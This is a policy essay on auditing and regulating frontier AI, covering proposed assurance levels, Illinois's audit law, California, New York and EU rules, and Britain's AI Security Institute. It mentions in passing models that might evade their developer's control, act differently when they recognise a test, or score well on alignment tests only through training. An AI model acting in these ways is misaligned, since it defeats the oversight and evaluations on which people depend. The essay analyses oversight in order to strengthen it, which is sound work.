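Someone also has to check the auditor. QinetiQ met most tests of independence, yet it signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation or have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia is studying a similar scheme, according to DLA Piper (2026). Any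 such overseer would need its own expertise and information, which the FAA lacked when it delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors may report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks with a model and the other spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in such a finding.

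| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety cases, and staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
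| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware and visits at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

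The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on what the company says. Suppose a classifier meant to block dangerous requests has a gap, as one of Anthropic's did for eleven months. An AAL-1 auditor might read that the classifier is running, test it on the public product and miss the gap. An AAL-2 auditor could find it by comparing the company's description with a sample of its logs, if the sample included the affected requests. At AAL-3, automatic monitoring should reveal the gap soon after it opens.

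Sampling is a serious limitation at AAL-2. If one of a company's 200 internal systems has dangerous permissions and the auditor examines 20 at random, the chance of finding it is only 10 per cent. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero.

The higher levels also depend on accounting for computing power, so that a company can't train a model in secret. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for a 30-day month, which is 72 million chip-hours, and can account for 90 per cent of them from its records. The missing 7.2 million chip-hours would be enough to run 10,000 chips all month, so a company with fairly good records could still hide a substantial training run. AAL-4 would need far more complete records, backed by checks on the hardware. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

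In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

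A high assurance level means that the auditor is confident in the findings, whether good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels have no stated error rates, unlike the 95 or 99 per cent confidence that engineers calculate for reactor software. Researchers could begin to estimate the error rates by planting known faults in a company's systems and records, with its consent, and measuring what share auditors find at each level.

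Under the proposal, each finding would also list the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse if these changed significantly. This rule would address a weakness in Utah's medical pilots, where the count of reviewed patients continues even if the company changes the AI. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, about once or twice a year. They would review releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor settings automatically.

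### What Illinois will require

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, they apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, which covers any material deviations from the rules, the company's internal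 controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state.

The Illinois requirements are much firmer than the accord, which has no comparable rules on conflicts or publication. DLA Piper adds that the auditor gets access to all necessary materials. Under Brundage and colleagues' framework, an Illinois audit could reach AAL-2 if the auditor tested the evidence directly, or remain close to AAL-1 if the auditor mostly accepted the company's statements. The developer still hires the auditor, and the ban on conditional payment doesn't remove the auditor's hope of being hired again next year.

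The audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's text lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The company decides what to promise on each subject. Since the state can fine it for breaking the framework, its lawyers have reason to keep the promises vague. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, about the price of one AAL-2 audit.

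An annual audit also comes too late to assure most models before deployment. A company that releases a model every three months could release three or four between audits, without needing a favourable report before each one. The auditor could discover afterwards that the company skipped a promised review, and the prospect of being caught may make skipping one less likely.

### Whether there is anything precise enough to audit

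Ajeya Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' statements about the risk of people losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, and there is no settled way to measure whether an increasingly powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

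An auditor can't show that a risk rated "very low" in one of Anthropic's risk reports is really "low" if the company hasn't defined either term. Illinois's numerical definition of catastrophe includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people after a model evades its developer's control, but it provides no method for estimating the chance of such an incident.

Brundage and colleagues largely concede the point about claims. They write that outside assessors have verified little, partly because companies haven't made specific enough claims, and that companies are often vague about how well their safeguards work. They and Cotra disagree about what to do first. Cotra accepts that auditors could be valuable but wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence now, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works,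 and outside scientists could reach their own conclusions. Everyone could also see which evaluators were competent, which would provide some of the checking that Brundage and colleagues want from an auditor of auditors.

Auditing can still begin with questions that have definite answers. Security is the easiest place to start, because penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and standard audits of company security are already mature businesses. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, needs newer methods. Auditors can also examine process, including whether the company completed its promised review before a release, who approved an exception, and whether a test environment was cut off from the internet. They can also check whether public statements are true, for instance whether the company ran a test as it described. This kind of check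 has already proved useful, when METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a statement about how it had trained Claude.

None of these checks requires a theory of whether a model will try to escape human control. They seem worth having regardless, because a simple check of the network connection could have prevented some of the incidents of 2026.

The reply is a weaker defence of the accord's broader aim, which includes monitoring alignment. A company could pass every check on its security, procedures and public statements and still be training a model with dangerous aims. Customers might then read a clean audit as proof that the model is safe. Auditors could reduce this danger by listing the questions they could not answer, including those about loss of control. A regulator could also require every company to answer the same specific questions, so that none could pass more easily by promising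 less.

Cotra's remedy also has a drawback, since some of the best evidence could help competitors or attackers if published. Her own team withheld the prompts it used in the Hugging Face investigation. Where companies can't publish the evidence, outsiders will have to rely on an auditor who has seen it.

### Who could do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, many of them in government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff in January 2026, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. If a shared deadline meant that each of the accord's six signatories needed ten such specialists at the same time, they would need 60 in total, nearly everyone at the two organisations even at the top of those ranges.

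Brundage and colleagues think that by drawing on universities, accounting firms and security companies, the field could probably provide AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits for every frontier developer, but not audits at the highest levels. Large firms know how to examine records and internal controls, while small research groups know how to test models, so a lead auditor could combine their work and take responsibility for the whole audit. Desai also thinks audits need both kinds of expertise.

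Strict rules on independence would make the pool smaller still, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for AI companies and own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let specialists who disclose a conflict do narrow technical work. Small auditors may also refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits they couldn't afford to fight. The paper recommends limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, as long as victims can still sue someone.

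Britain is trying to develop the profession. A 2024 government study estimated that 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance but only 84 specialised in it. Assurance of frontier models is a much narrower field still. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the government identified quality, skills and access to information as obstacles to growth. It promised an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors. These could eventually help buyers recognise a competent assessor, but training one takes much longer than the four weeks that the accord's signatories gave themselves to hire an auditor.

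## Government testing and the power to stop a release

The auditors that AI companies hire under the White House accord will depend on those companies for fees, whereas a government laboratory would not. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI.

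The institute also depends on the companies because it tests their models by agreement. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator. A company can decline to hand over a model, and the institute can't block the release of one it has tested and found dangerous.

### The models Britain did not get

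When Anthropic brought out Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it did not give the institute the model to test. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the British testers before. Anthropic offered the model only to a set of American organisations and wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access.

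It is less clear what OpenAI withheld. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story the next day. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month, but neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. The evidence shows that the institute missed Mythos 5.1 and that the White House wanted it to wait for other models too.

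A senior US official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The security reason is somewhat persuasive, because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software will find them in US government systems, and officials would want time to repair them. But it doesn't explain why British testers couldn't have worked at the same time under the same secrecy.

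For several weeks, an office in Washington had influenced what Britain's testers could see, but Washington had reversed the request by 12 October. The institute was by then testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan. When Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

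### Ten gaps in the British framework

The Commons committee published its findings on 18 November and listed ten gaps. Five of them bear directly on whether anyone could stop a dangerous release:

- Britain has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable.
- The state has no statutory power to obtain access to a model.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
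- No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment.

The others concern internal use and containment, incident reporting, releases that nobody can undo, liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

Without a definition of acceptable risk, AISI's results can achieve less. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that AISI found two OpenAI models had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. A British nuclear inspector with an equally worrying result could compare it with a published risk level and refuse permission to operate. AISI could publish its finding, but no rule determined what should happen next.

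Parliament would struggle to write a complete definition. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Parliament could begin with conditions that testers can already check, such as whether a public model's safeguards withstand skilled attackers for a stated number of hours.

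The five gaps also depend on one another. If the institute had a right of access but no power to stop a release, it could only warn people. Without that access, a minister who could stop a release would have to rely on the company's own evidence, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ", which is when an outside assessment matters most.

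The committee thinks no single law would be enough. Among other measures, it suggests a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. British employers already have a broad duty of this kind. A duty on AI developers could apply without a system of approvals, but a court or regulator might enforce it only after someone had been hurt.

### The fear of losing access

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law requiring independent testing before release. He thought it would be counter-productive and that no single country could pass such a law alone. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. According to Constantin, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

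Britain has less leverage over AI developers than over nuclear operators. Sizewell B is in Suffolk, so its operator can't avoid the British regulator by opening somewhere else. The leading AI developers are mostly in the US and China, and could respond to a British rule by releasing later in Britain or not at all. British companies would then have to defend themselves without tools that their attackers might have. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives the example of a weakness that someone had just discovered with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web.

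Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the US. The difference of four percentage points is only a rough guide to how many more releases Britain might see delayed or withheld under stricter regulation, because the EU differs from Britain in more than its AI law. Britain had no general law on frontier AI when companies delayed or withheld the 7 per cent. The figures also combine short delays with permanent refusals, which would have very different effects.

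In September the institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had kept the arrangement voluntary, which further weakens Reynolds's argument. But a law might have made the loss longer or harder to reverse, so the episode doesn't show that legislation is safe. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A company would then have to decide whether avoiding a test was worth losing its British customers.

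Reynolds's own government had already sought narrower powers on 19 October, when it tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the aim as understanding AI security incidents and preventing them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith, who opposes the amendment, describes it as granting powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. If an energy company relied on a model, for example, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

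The two positions are compatible, because the amendment concerns suppliers to essential services, while Reynolds was rejecting a duty on all frontier models. But the fear of losing access applies to both. An American developer that would leave Britain to avoid a pre-release test might also object if it were inspected because one of its customers runs a power station.

Reynolds prefers to rely on the regulators of each sector, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). One advantage is that a nuclear or medical regulator knows the setting and its hazards. However, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates the regulators, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A health regulator could ask a hospital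 how it limits its patching agent, but would find it much harder to learn whether the model inside the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Informal control in Washington

The US government tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI focuses on abilities that matter for national security, such as carrying out cyberattacks. Its testing, like AISI's, depends on agreements with developers. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release, according to Stan, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

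The White House has more influence than these agreements suggest. In July CNBC reported that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 release, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republication of CNBC's story. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. That may accurately describe the law, but Anthropic did keep Mythos 5.1 from the British institute.

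Informal control is quick, and it may have kept powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. But the government doesn't have to publish a standard or explain a refusal, so outsiders can't tell whether a restriction is based on test results, trade policy or a dispute with the company. Developers also have no obvious way to appeal. A formal licensing system would at least have written criteria and let developers challenge decisions in court.

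A 2026 federal proposal would require evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If the evaluating office could finish one assessment a month and three companies submitted models in the same month, it would miss the deadline for two of them, and those two models could be released without a completed evaluation. A developer could gain by submitting when the office was busiest.

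American chemicals law once had a similar default. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days or an extended review period. In 2016 Congress changed the law to require the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical first, and manufacturers have since complained about long delays. An understaffed evaluator exposes the public to risk if products can go ahead without its decision, and holds up useful products if they have to wait for one. Requiring a decision does give companies a reason to lobby for a better-funded evaluator.

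Compulsory evaluation could be useful even if the government had no power to block a release. A company that released a model against a published warning would have to explain itself to customers, insurers and perhaps a court. The findings would have to be published, because a company could ignore confidential ones with few consequences.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as Illinois's law. Developers above both thresholds must publish and follow a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and much less if someone is in imminent danger.

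SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and requires large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state. It does not require a developer to let the state test a model or to wait for a reply before releasing it. A company may publish its report and release the model on the same day. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

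New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers also have to register with the state, but the state does not assess their models' safety as part of registration. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition.

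That deletion removed the only standard of acceptance in either law that the company would not have written itself. The prohibition was vague and left the initial judgement to the developer, but a court could have asked whether that judgement was reasonable. Under the current laws, a court can ask whether the company published a framework, followed it and told the truth. Illinois's audits will check much the same things from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires approval before release.

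### Model reports and self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority a legal right to examine a model. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

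A code of practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply with the Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter promises to send the Commission's AI Office a model report describing the model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has supplied an interim version. The AI Office does not have to approve the report. Companies may decline to sign, as Meta did, but must then show by other means that they comply.

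The code also requires independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A developer can do without them if the new model is similarly safe to or safer than one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, its risk assessment must account for the extra uncertainty.

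The first exception avoids wasting scarce specialists on repeating every outside test for a minor update, and the second keeps a shortage of evaluators from preventing all releases. But the developer has to judge, partly from its own tests, that its new model is similarly safe before outsiders have examined it. Boeing made a comparable judgement when it treated the wider use of MCAS as covered by its earlier analysis. The second exception is easiest to use when evaluators are busiest, which may be when several companies are racing to release.

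Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and continue only if the model stays within it. This makes the code stricter than Anthropic's risk reports, which did not state a limit for "low" risk. The company still chooses the limit, though the AI Office can question it.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the most that California can seek for a violation.

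These powers work best after release. Withdrawing a model that runs on the developer's own computers is fairly simple, but a recall can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

The Act regulates high-risk AI systems according to their use. They include systems that sort job applications, mark examinations or help decide who gets credit. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment that covers requirements including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider does this itself, making it a first-party assessment against requirements set by law. A company that sells recruitment software, for example, checks its own documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU rules.

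Providers of certain biometric systems need an outside certifier if they haven't fully applied recognised standards. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a certifier that can refuse certification. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in the original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration's change plans for medical AI follow the same principle.

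Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies need were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Access, timing, standards and refusal

| Regime | Access to the model | Timing | Standard of acceptance | Power to refuse |
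|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | By agreement | Usually before release | None in law | None |
| US federal testing | By agreement | Before release | None that binds a release | None in CAISI's agreements; informal White House pressure |
| US proposal of 2026 | Compulsory evaluation | Before release, with a deadline | No test that a model must pass | None |
| California and New York | No right to test | Documents due by release | The company's own framework | No approval needed; fines for violations |
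| EU, general-purpose models | The Commission can require it | Report due around release; enforcement mostly afterwards | The company's own limits, which the Commission can challenge | No approval needed; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| EU, high-risk systems | Authorities can require documents and, in some cases, source code | Assessment before sale | Requirements in law, supported by technical standards | A certifier can refuse where the law requires one; authorities can withdraw a system |

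None of these regimes combines all four elements for frontier models, as nuclear regulation does for reactors. The EU comes closest, but the developer of a general-purpose model still decides when to release it, and the regulator can intervene once it knows of a danger. This authority is more like California's power to take a driverless car off the freeway than the nuclear inspectorate's power to withhold fuel.

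### The case for a licence

Under a licensing system, a developer could not release a model until a regulator had accepted its evidence. The main argument for licensing is that a company gains from an early release while other people bear much of the risk. Licensing would also help assessors get the evidence they need. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not obtain a hazard analysis, but a licensing body could refuse to continue its review until it had one.

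Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a company releases a new model every three months and each review takes three months, its customers are always one model behind. People who use AI to repair software would have to wait too, while attackers might already have similar tools from a country that doesn't require licences. The regulator could shorten the wait for some defenders by letting them use the model during the review. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a handful of partners under Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity initiative, so partial release is practical. Defenders with early access would need strict controls, since the model would still be unlicensed.

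Capacity may be the harder limit. The FAA spent more than 60,000 staff hours on its second review of the 737 MAX. If AISI's 100 or so specialists each worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing else, they could complete between two and three reviews of that size annually. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on one day in September. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and at that rate the same specialists could complete some 300 a year, but its reviewers mainly examined an argument and did not test the model themselves. A licensing body would have to choose a depth between the two, and probably vary it with how much a new model differs from the last.

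The regulator could come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. It would recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to. Large developers might also support expensive requirements that keep out new competitors. A $1 million assessment is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could use up a fifth of a start-up's $5 million budget. Requiring licences only for the most capable models would exempt most small firms.

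A government could also misuse licensing to favour companies that please it. The White House's control over access shows that this danger exists even without a licensing law. Voluntary testing is also prone to capture, because an institute that can lose access has a reason to avoid offending the companies and governments that provide it. A right of access would remove some of that pressure.

A more fundamental objection is that regulators have no agreed standard for measuring whether a model would undermine human control, so Cotra's doubt about auditing applies to licensing too. A regulator might never license anything if it demanded proof, and might officially endorse dangerous models if it accepted good scores on current tests. Even without an agreed standard, a regulator could refuse a licence over faults that auditors can already check for, or because a company would not supply evidence.

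A right of access and a power to stop would cost less than full licensing and would address two of the gaps the Commons committee identified. If testers found that a model's safeguards had failed, an authority could suspend the affected service without having reviewed every earlier release. This would suit models that stay on the developer's computers but would do little about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The argument for approval before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models.

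Such models are also the hardest for one country to control. Chinese developers release many of them, and if Britain refused to allow a release, someone abroad could still download the model and use it against a British hospital. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.
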